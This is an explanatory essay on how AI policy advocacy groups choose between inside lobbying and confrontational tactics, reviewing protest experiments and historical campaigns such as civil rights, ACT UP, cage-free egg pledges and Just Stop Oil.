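# How AI policy advocates can build influence without alienating potential allies, and when confrontation backfires

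## Who is trying to influence AI policy, and which tactics count as confrontational?

AI policy advocacy is the effort, mostly by people outside government, to shape what the law requires of companies that build and use artificial intelligence. It includes expert advice, lobbying, lawsuits, street protest and election spending. Before 2023 it was a small field that few voters had heard of. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). But more voters cited other concerns, including corruption and the cost of living, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

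People who want governments to restrain AI disagree about tactics. Some meet officials in private and draft clauses for them. Others march, or promise to unseat politicians who vote against restrictions. Critics of the private approach say it leaves the companies in charge, while critics of public pressure say it frightens off lawmakers who were nearly persuaded.

### The camps

AI safety advocates are at the centre of that argument. They want policy that lowers the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including the possibility that humans lose control of it, and they worry mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They differ widely on how much restraint they want. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier development until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers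 in several countries, wants them to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans in every domain. Others would settle for binding rules on the leading developers. In an earlier edition of the field guide, Gage describes the main dispute within this camp as one between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders want to shut down frontier development entirely, and people closer to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic.

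AI ethics advocates focus on existing harms, such as discriminatory hiring and face-recognition systems, mass surveillance, and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to work on such problems. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains that some AI ethics advocates regard talk of extinction as a distraction. This accounts for much of the coldness between them and the advocates who worry about extinction, though both groups want regulation.

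Child-safety groups such as Fairplay and Encode want companies to have a legal duty of care to young users and to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also wants accountability but opposes age checks, which it sees as an identity checkpoint on the internet. Unions also want different things. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, is fighting for consent and payment when companies train AI on creative work, while the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring. According to Gage, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has not brought its members to a single position.

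Populists care more about who controls AI than about what it is. On the left, they include Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and two political committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, that campaign against candidates friendly to the industry. On the right, the best known is Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* also names Republican officials such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, and lists limits on children's access to chatbots and on data-centre construction among the ideas circulating on the right. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both called for restrictions at the same Washington conference. According to Texas Public Radio, Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and a national regulator. Their positions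 on China were nearly opposite, with Sanders seeking a treaty and Bannon seeking to cut China off completely from American AI.

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few legal restraints. They argue that AI will bring medical advances and higher living standards, and that regulation would slow its development and might let China overtake the United States. Their main political group is Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. Its backers want a single federal law that would override state AI laws, which is known as federal preemption.

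AI companies do not all back the same side. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for binding rules on frontier developers, while the Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Gage's figures. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both funding networks as promoters of AI funded largely by tech money, so Public First is not the industry's enemy.

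The camps mean different things by "safety," so a senator who has "heard from the safety people" could have heard from almost any of them. Gage lists four meanings: for AI safety advocates it is preventing extinction, for AI ethics advocates it is preventing discrimination, for Trump's populist supporters it is protecting children, and for accelerationists it is a pretext for companies to capture their regulators.

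### The inside game and the outside game

The inside game means seeking change from within institutions, through expert advice, lobbying, negotiation, or a job in a ministry or an AI laboratory. The outside game means putting public pressure on those institutions through campaigns, protest and elections. Insiders need access, which the institution can withdraw, while outsiders need many supporters, money, or some other way to make it harder for the institution to refuse.

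AI safety advocates long preferred working with insiders to campaigning publicly, partly out of temperament and partly because they feared that loud warnings about very powerful AI would make people want to build it. The fear had some basis. *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

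Quiet advocacy also got results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set transparency rules for AI developers, and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired specialists from the leading labs to evaluate models. The article also says advocates influenced the testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay parts of its Act.

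Several things led advocates to appeal to the public after 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had given the public a reason to care. Leicht, who criticizes the shift in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, attributed it to political adversity and a lack of recent policy wins. The opposition also became well funded when Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who had spent years doing technical research and persuading experts, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hunger strikes and street protests followed, but they remain small. A San Francisco rally in March 2026 drew about 200 people, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history.

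Leaders in the field seem to have changed their minds as well. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. The post's author works on advocacy and admits a stake in that conclusion. "Advocacy" in such a survey can include private briefings as well as marches.

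The field still uses both inside and outside tactics, sometimes within one organisation. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives, so its staff may meet legislators whom its supporters have just contacted.

### Five things that "confrontational" runs together

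A confrontational tactic is an action that burdens its target or publicly condemns it. In ordinary use, "confrontational" covers at least five different things, and AI politics has examples of each.

- Harsh language: Bannon called the chief executives of the leading AI firms the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", as Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* reported.
- Radical demands: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.
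- Disruption: Hollywood's writers went on strike, in part over the use of AI.
- Lawbreaking: members of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Far more seriously, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.
- Threats to a politician's seat or a company's business: Guardrails Action wrote to politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. On the business side, local campaigners helped to block or delay dozens of data-centre projects in early 2026.

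Groups with radical demands don't always use confrontational tactics, and some groups with moderate demands do. PauseAI makes one of the most radical demands in the field but forbids its members any illegal activity. ControlAI drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence and took a conventional route with it. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the UK Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Insulate Britain, a climate group, sat down on major roads to demand home insulation, which hardly anyone objects to.

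Advocates can lose allies through words alone. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired the broadcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman, who had broken no law and disrupted nothing, said he regretted the phrase and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

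The definition also includes people who would not think of themselves as confrontational. Leading the Future announced at its launch that it would oppose candidates who do not share its agenda. Like the letter from Guardrails Action, this is a threat to politicians' seats, but it has much more money behind it.

Keeping the five separate matters when interpreting evidence, because we can learn very little about how a senator reacts to a well-funded opponent from an experiment on how people react to a blocked road. Even "lawbreaking" is too broad a category for most purposes, since it covers both sitting in a doorway and arson.

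### What it means for a tactic to backfire

A tactic backfires when it leaves the advocates' aim worse off than if they had not acted. "Worse off" can refer to support for the group that acts, support for its cause, support for its moderate allies, or what becomes law, and these may not all change in the same direction.

In a hypothetical case, a parliament is debating a bill that would require AI companies to admit outside inspectors. Halt Now, a group that wants all AI research to stop, blocks a motorway for a morning. The Inspection League, which helped write the bill, takes no part in the protest. The blockade lowers approval of Halt Now by eight points, leaves opinion on regulating AI unchanged, and raises approval of the League by five points, since the League now looks like the sensible alternative. The protest has backfired on Halt Now's own popularity but helped the League's. Whether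 Halt Now should regret it depends largely on what happens to the bill, which can't be known from the polls alone.

The League gained here through a contrast effect, in which a moderate group looks more reasonable because a radical one is visible beside it. If voters had taken the two groups for one, the League could as easily have lost ground through guilt by association. Leicht fears that outcome for AI safety organisations, because he thinks a popular movement would link them in the public mind to "perceived crackpot protesters" (quoted in Transformer).

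Insulate Britain may be an example of the happier result. The public disliked its roadblocks, and the group said its direct action had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, nevertheless credits the roadblocks with a large rise in attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups gained influence and won policy changes. The case is only suggestive, because British energy bills were rising steeply at around the same time and insulation might have become a political issue without the roadblocks.

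That doubt applies to nearly every claim that a campaign backfired or succeeded. Judging such a claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody can observe. If the inspection bill fails the week after the blockade, but the companies' lobbyists already had the votes to kill it, then the blockade didn't change the legal outcome, however bad the headlines were. If the bill passes, but without its main clause, which was removed to placate angry commuters, then the protest did backfire on the policy outcome, even though the advocates may see the bill's passage as a success.

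It is easy to give political spending too much credit for the 2026 midterm results. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. But Gage warns that most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effects of the money and the wave are "hard to separate". Similarly, at least 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, but NDTV Profit notes that many of them held safe seats and would presumably have won anyway.

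Quiet campaigns deserve the same suspicion. By May 2026 ControlAI had persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement, mostly by writing to them cold. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 forum analysis, compares that figure with other British campaigns that sought endorsements from individual members, to assess whether it is as impressive as it sounds. The comparison is a sensible measure of effort, but it does not show what the signatories would have done without the campaign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also commits them only to binding regulation of the most powerful systems, well short of the ban in the group's bill.

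Researchers can approximate the missing comparison with an experiment. They show one randomly selected group a report of a protest, show another group something else, and measure the difference in opinion. This method suits the first three outcomes. Researchers can't randomly assign protests to parliaments, so evidence about the fourth outcome has to come from past campaigns, where rival explanations are much harder to rule out.

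## Do disruptive protests cost a cause public support?

In most experiments, people who read about a disruptive protest like the protesters less afterward. The results are mixed on whether people also turn against the cause, and some suggest that more moderate groups in the same movement benefit from the disruption.

### The activist's dilemma

The best-known experiments study extreme protest, which psychologists define as actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six of these experiments. Three were preregistered, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants read about activists for animal rights, against abortion or against Donald Trump, among others. In some versions the activists protested moderately, and in others they took actions such as blocking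 a highway or vandalising property.

In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics. In five, their negative reactions also lowered their support for the movement's central cause. Someone who read about a blockade by animal rights activists might become less supportive of animal rights as well as of the activists. Participants' politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference.

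The researchers tested an explanation in the last three experiments. A reader judges the action immoral, perhaps because the drivers stuck behind the blockade have done nothing wrong. She then feels less emotional connection to the activists, identifies with them less (no longer sees them as people like herself), and withdraws her support. People's answers fit this order, but the statistical analysis can't prove that each step causes the next.

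Disruptive protests also lost support among people who sympathised with the cause. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals supported anti-Trump protesters less when they had caused a traffic jam to keep his supporters from a campaign event. AI safety advocates therefore shouldn't assume that people who already worry about AI will forgive a blockade.

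In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take part in extreme protest, and they believed it would win their causes more popular support.

The "dilemma" is that actions that reduce popular support can also draw attention and put pressure on institutions. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) quotes the researchers as saying that some activists aren't seeking popular support and protest to express themselves, without calculating the effects. Willer told Stanford that protesters against a repressive dictatorship might keep their moral standing despite extreme actions, because the public would see them as striking back at something worse. He and his co-authors suggest that activists explain their reasons on the spot, for instance with signs about the urgency of the cause.

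### What happens to the moderates

Two of the same researchers then studied how a radical group affects support for a more moderate group in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement, one of them a moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the other group's tactics and demands separately, so that it could have radical tactics with moderate demands, or the reverse.

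In the first experiment, on animal rights, the first group used either moderate tactics (marches and teach-ins) or radical ones (blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in animal blood, with some activists advocating violence). Its goal was either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. In the second experiment, on climate change, the radical version of the group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

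In both experiments, the moderate group got more support when the other group used radical tactics than when it was peaceful. In one, the moderate group's support averaged 5.25 with radical tactics and 5.01 with peaceful ones, on a seven-point scale. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.15 and 69.31 on a 100-point scale, and radical tactics also made people more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or go to its events. These gains are small, each about a seventh of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely people's answers vary.

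Radical tactics reduced support for the groups that used them by much more than they raised support for the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Support for the broader cause did not measurably fall in either experiment, and the pattern was the same among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

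Radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, roughly twice the drop radical tactics caused. Unlike radical tactics, they did not raise support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence about the group than its stated aims, which the group can tailor to its audience.

This result counts against a popular argument about the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable. The argument is that a group demanding a total ban makes ordinary regulation look modest. PauseAI resembles the group in the experiments that had radical demands and peaceful tactics. If the result carries over to AI, PauseAI's demand makes it less popular and does little to help moderate groups. But the experiments measured only how ordinary people feel about groups. A legislator choosing between two bills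 might well find the weaker one more attractive because the stronger one exists.

In the first experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates less when the group using them also had radical demands. Support rose from 4.90 to 5.32 when that group's demands were moderate, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when they were radical. This difference may be noise, since it narrowly missed statistical significance and the climate experiment showed a gain in both cases.

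Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours a contrast effect, because participants read about one group straight after the other, which invites comparison. Outside an experiment, someone might see a blockade on the news in March and first hear of a moderate group in June, by which time they may lump all climate activists together. The researchers found a hint of this in their second experiment, where radical tactics had a negative effect on the moderate group once the analysis accounted for participants' impression that other people supported the moderates.

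*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found the contrast effect less consistent. Participants read invented newspaper articles about movements that were entirely peaceful, entirely violent, or mixed. In a British experiment with 485 people, on a campaign for greener university catering, the peaceful group gained support when the movement also included a violent group. In an American experiment with 455 people, on fracking, the contrast mainly reduced support for the violent group. Sympathisers there reacted more strongly than others to the choice of tactics. The researchers had expected this, partly because they measured support by people's willingness to join or donate, which opponents of a cause wouldn't do anyway.

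### Does the damage spread to the cause?

The most worrying result for disruptive groups comes from a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger when the protest was more extreme. The protests did not increase support for a moderate climate group.

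Other recent experiments suggest that disruptive protests can make activists less popular without reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. In both experiments, they thought worse of the disruptive activists. But in the British experiment, which asked more detailed questions, the disruptive protest left people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it than the rally did. It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that people disliked mass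 obstruction by climate activists, but it had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals.

The studies may disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. A person can become more worried about the climate and still oppose a carbon tax that she now associates with people she dislikes. That doesn't explain everything, since the French participants became less willing to join the movement while the British ones became more willing to take action. Where the two conflict, the French experiment deserves more weight because it is much larger and has a control group, which can show whether a protest did harm or just did less good than a march.

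None of these experiments asked about AI, and an AI cause may be more likely to lose support. Nylund suggests that support for climate action may survive an unpopular protest because many people already see the problem as urgent. Feinberg and colleagues similarly thought extreme protest was unlikely to change opinions on questions the public has argued over for decades. Most people have had only a few years to form a view on advanced AI, so a bad first impression of the people warning about it could do more damage.

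### Just Stop Oil

In experiments, participants read a few paragraphs about a protest, often an invented one. Researchers can test the effects of real protests and their newspaper coverage by studying Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences.

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it commissioned a representative YouGov survey before the protests and surveyed 1,415 of the same people again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to the results published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

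That rise alone proves little, because the COP27 climate summit was taking place at the same time. The researchers therefore looked at individual respondents and found that those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. But people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about everything to do with the climate, which might have produced the same pattern. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it didn't. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them, as it did in the experiments.

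People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more became, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policies, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. There were also signs of polarization. Among people who had never identified much with Friends of the Earth, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policies, while among those who identified with it more, greater awareness went with higher support. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness and support, but not when they looked at changes over the two weeks.

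In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign. They combined newspaper coverage with opinion polls, and asked separately whether the group turned the public against climate policy or climate activism, whether it harmed climate policy itself, and whether it led to repression. Davis and Finnerty disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that practise civil disobedience.

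The group was very good at getting into the papers. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march that drew hundreds or thousands of times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet Just Stop Oil received more coverage that month for much smaller actions. It had less success in getting its message across. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. In April 2022, 19 of 27 *Guardian* articles about the group clearly stated its demand, but by June 2023 only two of 34 did so. When the researchers surveyed 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil and only 17 individuals could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted. (The sample was not representative.)

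The public disliked the group, with only 16% viewing it favourably, but remained as worried about climate change as before. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on the licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the change came from Conservative voters, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters shifted slightly towards a ban, so the issue became more polarised. By February 2025 the balance had returned to roughly where it began.

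Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the Conservative government, which argued that new licences would make Britain less dependent on Russian energy. They reason that Just Stop Oil could hardly have turned people against a ban when so few knew that it wanted one. I am only partly convinced that this clears the group of blame.

Voters can be put off a policy when a minister links it to a group, even if they don't know what the group wants. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, made such a link when he called Labour, which favoured the ban, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The polls can't separate the effect of his attack from that of the argument about Russia.

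The clearest damage from Just Stop Oil's protests was to the treatment of protesters. In 2023, only 29% of the public favoured prison for non-violent disruptive protest when the question named no group. In a 2024 poll, a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The Conservative government cited the group to justify stricter protest laws, though the public already backed tougher rules before the group became known. Those laws also apply to other movements, including any that form around AI.

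The study found that the group was neither effective nor counterproductive in shifting opinion on climate policy. Labour banned new licences once in government, but Berglund and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

### Reach and effect per person

James Ozden, who runs Social Change Lab, objects that experiments like those of Feinberg and colleagues leave out the main reason for disruption. In his short critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he points out that everyone in an experiment has to read about the protest. In real life, most people never hear of a peaceful march, while a blockade may lead the evening news, so a blockade could persuade more people overall even if it persuades each person less.

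Suppose one group marches for an AI inspection bill and another blocks a motorway for it. The number of supporters each protest wins is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change in support among them.

| Protest | People reached | Change in support | Supporters gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100,000 | +2 percentage points | +2,000 |
| Blockade, if it persuades weakly | 5,000,000 | +0.5 points | +25,000 |
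| Blockade, if it repels weakly | 5,000,000 | −0.5 points | −25,000 |

An experiment comparing the two protests would favour the march whether the blockade's effect was weakly positive or negative, because the march does more good per person who hears about it. But if the effect is weakly positive, the blockade wins over twelve times as many supporters as the march. Ozden's objection therefore holds, but only if the blockade's effect is positive. If it is negative, more publicity does more harm. Researchers can tell whether the effect is positive or negative only by including people who read about no protest. The French team included such a group and found that extreme protests reduced support.

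The calculation also assumes that everyone who hears about the blockade hears about the bill. If only 14% do, which is the share of Just Stop Oil articles that mentioned licences, the weakly persuasive blockade gains 3,500 supporters from the 700,000 people who hear about the bill. The other 4.3 million hear only about the blockade. If one in a thousand of them turns against the bill out of annoyance, the blockade loses 4,300 people, more than it won over.

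Publicity can also help a cause by making people care more about something they already believe. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, also by Ozden, cites polling from Extinction Rebellion's two weeks of disruption in London, when the share of people naming the environment as a top issue rose from roughly 18% to 28%. An experiment would probably miss most of this effect because it makes every participant think about the issue. Making people care more could matter for AI, which was not voters' top concern in the midterms. Just Stop Oil had some success in drawing attention to its issue. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group, although the government's own fight over licences was in the news by then. In the months when the group received the most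 coverage, the coverage focused on the group itself, and mentions of licences did not rise to match.

### When contrast beats guilt by association

A moderate group is most likely to benefit from a radical one if the public can easily tell them apart. In the experiments, the researchers made this easy by giving each group its own name and a paragraph describing what it does. Friends of the Earth had a similar advantage, since about half the British public already supported it before the M25 protests. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where factions are easier to tell apart.

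Moderate AI groups have a harder time distinguishing themselves from radical ones. A casual reader could easily confuse the law-abiding PauseAI with Stop AI, which blockaded OpenAI. A little-known moderate group can't rely on its reputation to set it apart, so it would need its own name, staff and funding, and a public position on tactics adopted before anything goes wrong. Simpson and colleagues expect an explicit break with the radicals to strengthen the contrast, although the moderate groups in their study never made one.

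Opponents will try to persuade the public that the moderate and radical groups are really one. The same researchers warn that if this works, whether or not the claim is true, the moderates' gain could shrink or become a loss. Shapps's line about Labour was one such attempt.

The effect of violence is less clear. Ozden writes in Waging Nonviolence that researchers have found the benefit to moderates only when the radicals were non-violent. The experiments don't fully support this. In the one by Simpson and colleagues, moderates gained support even though the radical climate activists threw stones at people's cars. Dasch and colleagues also found a gain for moderates presented alongside a group that had injured a security guard. But these experiments used brief descriptions of fictional groups, which are very different from weeks of news about a real attack like the one on Sam Altman's home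 in April 2026. Dasch and colleagues also cite a study which found that a riot during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona reduced support for the movement as a whole.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might benefit from "strategically deploying" radicals whose tactics differ from their own. That looks risky, because if a journalist discovered that a respectable AI policy group had helped plan a radical group's blockade, the public would have good reason to treat the two groups as one.

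## When has confrontation changed policy in other fields?

The main evidence on whether confrontation changes laws comes from past campaigns, and it is mixed. Civil rights marchers, AIDS activists and animal welfare groups won concessions from institutions that had resisted them. In 2009, American environmental groups instead negotiated a climate bill with large companies, and it failed in the Senate.

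### Civil rights protest and the white vote

Civil rights activists in the 1960s protested against segregated shops and local officials, but they also wanted to win over white voters in other parts of the country and, through them, Congress. According to *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), they often protested in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening television news. They chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers on camera.

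Wasow, a political scientist, studied how such protests affected votes and whether violence by protesters changed the effect. He looked at counties within 100 miles of a black-led protest in the two years before a presidential election. He compared each county's votes across the 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the result. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow treats the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for black interests, because the Democrats had by then become the party of civil rights.

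Riots may have broken out near places that were already turning against the Democrats, which would make the riots look more damaging than they were. Wasow therefore used rainfall to isolate their effect. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 protests turned violent, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, and it falls regardless of how a county is about to vote, so it affected where riots happened almost at random. Using only the differences in rioting that rainfall predicted, Wasow estimated that the riots lowered the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearby white counties. Rain earlier or later that month, when there were few riots, had no detectable link with the vote in November.

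Without the rainfall method, the same riots appear to have lowered the Democratic vote share by only 1.6 to 1.8 points, which is the safer estimate. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 ways, besides the one a researcher has in mind, that weather might affect an outcome. Rain that week could have kept people away from peaceful vigils for King, and Wasow's checks on other weeks can't rule that out. But even an effect of about two points could have mattered. When Wasow simulated the 1968 election without the riots, Hubert Humphrey, a lead author of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, beat Richard Nixon about three times in four.

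Newspaper coverage is a plausible explanation. In thousands of articles about 500 protests, reporters used the word "march" about two and a half times as often when the protesters were nonviolent, and "shot" about three times as often when they were violent. When police attacked peaceful marchers, coverage increased and still focused on rights. When protesters were violent, coverage focused on disorder regardless of how the police behaved.

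The effect on legislation is less clear. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act five months after police beat marchers at Selma. It also passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which banned discrimination in housing, one week after King's death, while cities were still recovering from the riots. But that Act included an anti-riot measure that conservatives wanted. Wasow accepts that violence may lead to concessions as well as repression, and he cites research on the 1992 Los Angeles riot that found support rose for some education ballot measures.

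Other scholars have questioned how widely Wasow's result applies. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones. Current Affairs (2020) published a critic's dispute with Wasow over whether scholars should ask this question about protesters at all. The nonviolent protests that gained votes were highly confrontational and often broke the law, so his study is not an argument against street protest.

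### AIDS activists and drug trials

ACT UP, founded in New York in 1987 by people with AIDS and their allies, wanted quicker access to experimental drugs. New drugs usually took years to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and many AIDS patients did not have that long to live. In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them. In May 1990 the group held a similar protest at the National Institutes of Health, which ran the government's AIDS trials.

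Meanwhile, Iris Long, a chemist, taught some members how drug trials worked, and the group's treatment committee wrote proposals that officials could examine line by line. The activists pressed for "parallel track", which would let patients who couldn't join a trial take the drug while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research and had been a target of the activists' anger, met with them and publicly backed the idea in June 1989. That autumn, patients began receiving the drug ddI outside the trials. Activists later won seats on the committees that planned the research.

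Those two changes closely matched what ACT UP had asked for, which is fairly good evidence that it influenced them. Its claim to have sped up drug approval in general is weaker, because the Reagan administration wanted lighter regulation and drug companies wanted faster approval. The FDA issued rules to speed up approval less than two weeks after the 1988 protest, but a task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush had requested them that summer.

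ACT UP was less successful against a target that had no reason to concede. In December 1989 its members disrupted Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York, partly over the Catholic Church's opposition to condoms. The protest was widely condemned, and the Church did not change its teaching. Working with officials also strained the group. In 1992 several treatment specialists left to form their own organisation after other members came to distrust their closeness to the government.

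### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have used threats to companies' reputations to get hens out of cages. They usually begin by talking to a company privately. If that fails, they may organise protests or shame the company in the media, "which usually leads to a commitment", according to a research plan published by The Humane League, a charity that runs such campaigns. More than 2,750 companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), written for the same charity.

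Pledges are easy to make, so a better test is whether companies keep them. By July 2025, companies had met 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had met only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Since they had met over nine in ten of the earlier pledges, the rate for those due in 2025 must be well below 64%.

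Some observers expected less progress. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, cited an early forecast that companies would keep just under half of new animal welfare pledges, and a survey in which the largest American egg producers predicted that most hens would still be in cages in 2025. The producers were narrowly right, since about 46% of American hens are now cage-free, up from 6% in 2015.

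The timing suggests that the campaigns caused many of the pledges. According to Faunalytics, research by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, showed that large companies often made pledges just after campaigners targeted them and that pledges dried up when the campaigns paused. The main rival explanation for the change on farms is legislation, since ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the European Union banned the most restrictive cages from 2012.

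*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, a Rethink Priorities study of 44 countries over 13 years, estimates that each additional corporate cage-free pledge in a country raised the share of cage-free hens by 0.035 percentage points, after accounting for legislation and bird flu. The plausible range was 0.01 to 0.06. If the effects add up, 100 more pledges would raise the share by about 3.5 points. The evidence that pledges help hens is stronger than the evidence that protests, rather than polite requests, produce the pledges. According to Faunalytics, nobody has a movement-wide record of which companies faced which tactics and when.

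### Insulate Britain

In autumn 2021, Insulate Britain's supporters blocked the M25 and other major roads, some gluing their hands to the tarmac. They wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to produce, within four months, a legally binding plan to insulate every home by 2030 (Sattar, 2021, *Insulate Britain necessary or counterproductive*). After three weeks, 72% of the public opposed the protests, according to a YouGov poll cited by InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups.

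Even so, the University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain* noted that a small number of activists had got their demands printed in national newspapers. The group's name helped, since reporters could hardly mention it without saying what the group wanted. Articles about Just Stop Oil, by contrast, rarely mentioned oil and gas licences.

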